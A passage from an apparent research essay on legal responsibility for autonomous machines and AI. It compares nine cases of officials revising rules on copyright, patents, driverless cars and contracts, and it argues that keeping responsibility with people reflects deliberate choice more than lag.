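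Their method partly guarantees this result, because they left out laws that legislators pass early out of fear of a technology. They cite the European Parliament's report on robots as a case of legislators acting on technological change alone. Still, several rows fit their conclusion. The Copyright Office and the OECD made their revisions once generative AI was in wide use. The two bodies that moved early, the Office of Technology Assessment and the European Parliament, changed no binding rule. Article 34 bis is the exception. Driverless cars could not become common in countries whose law forbade them, so the law had to change before society did.

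### Lag or choice

The intervals between revisions may mean that officials lag behind machines, or that they change their description of the machine when they have to and deliberately keep responsibility with people. Some legal scholars favour the second kind of explanation in general. In *Does Technology Drive Law*, Jones (2017) questions the belief that law cannot keep up with technology, which she thinks has gone unexamined for decades. Kaminski and Jones argue in *Constructing AI Speech* that law shapes technology according to what a society values. On that view, calling a program a tool or a driver is a decision about how to treat it.

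The rule that people are responsible for what their machines do has become more explicit as machines have become more autonomous, which suggests that officials did not keep it only out of habit. The American contract rules of 1999 bound people to what their programs did partly because a tool has no will of its own. Australia's 2026 standard for agents gives no such reason and makes a named person accountable even for decisions that an agent takes autonomously. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself. Officials also considered treating machines as more than tools and rejected the idea. Of the two boldest departures, the Australian judgment that let a machine be an inventor lasted less than nine months, and the European Parliament's interest in electronic persons lasted less than four years.

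The wording of some texts shows the same intention. In 2024, UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would think a system had a will. NHTSA called Google's software both the driver and an item of equipment. It used the first label to apply a safety standard and the second to keep the manufacturer responsible for the software.

Responsibility stayed with people, but there were some large changes in who bore it. UNCITRAL moved it from the party that had a system programmed to the party that uses it. The *OQ* judgment extended it from the bank to the credit agency, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves it from the person in the driver's seat to a company. For someone facing a fine or a claim, these changes matter far more than how officials describe the machine. In copyright and patent law the issue is credit, and officials have been willing to leave a picture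 or an invention without an owner.

Deliberate choice therefore explains the attribution rules better than lag does, but lag better explains the detailed rules needed to make attribution work. In the Law Commission's example of false statements to investors, attributing the statements to the company may not be enough to convict it. Nobody chose that result, which arises because the offence's drafters expected a person to have known what the company was saying.

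### What nine chosen cases can support

The table includes only cases in which officials revised something. A sample of positions they left unchanged would make officials look slower to act, or more satisfied with their rules, and the table doesn't show how common such positions are. Three rows are American, one is British, two come from the European Union and three from international bodies, so no row covers national law in Asia, Africa or Latin America. A Chinese row might look different, since a Beijing court in 2023 recognized a man as the author of an image he had made through prompts and adjustments, while the US Copyright Office was refusing to register Jason Allen's AI-generated image.

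The triggers for the revisions are less certain than the dates. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues that individual case studies of slow rulemaking cannot support broad causal claims without enough variation to compare. It cites a 1992 study of 150 American environmental rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took, although many people had blamed the review for delays. In the nine cases, too, a trigger that seems obvious may have made little difference.

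Two pairs of cases come closest to a fair comparison. In the late 1980s, American and British legislators faced the same question about authorship and the same machines, and both had advice that existing law was adequate. Companies lobbied for a new rule in Britain, nobody with much money did so in the United States, and only Britain legislated. That makes lobbying the best supported of the five triggers. In 2025 the Trump administration took over both the Patent Office's guidance and the defence of the Copyright Office's position in court. It withdrew the guidance but defended the copyright position, so a change of government alone was not enough to cause a revision.
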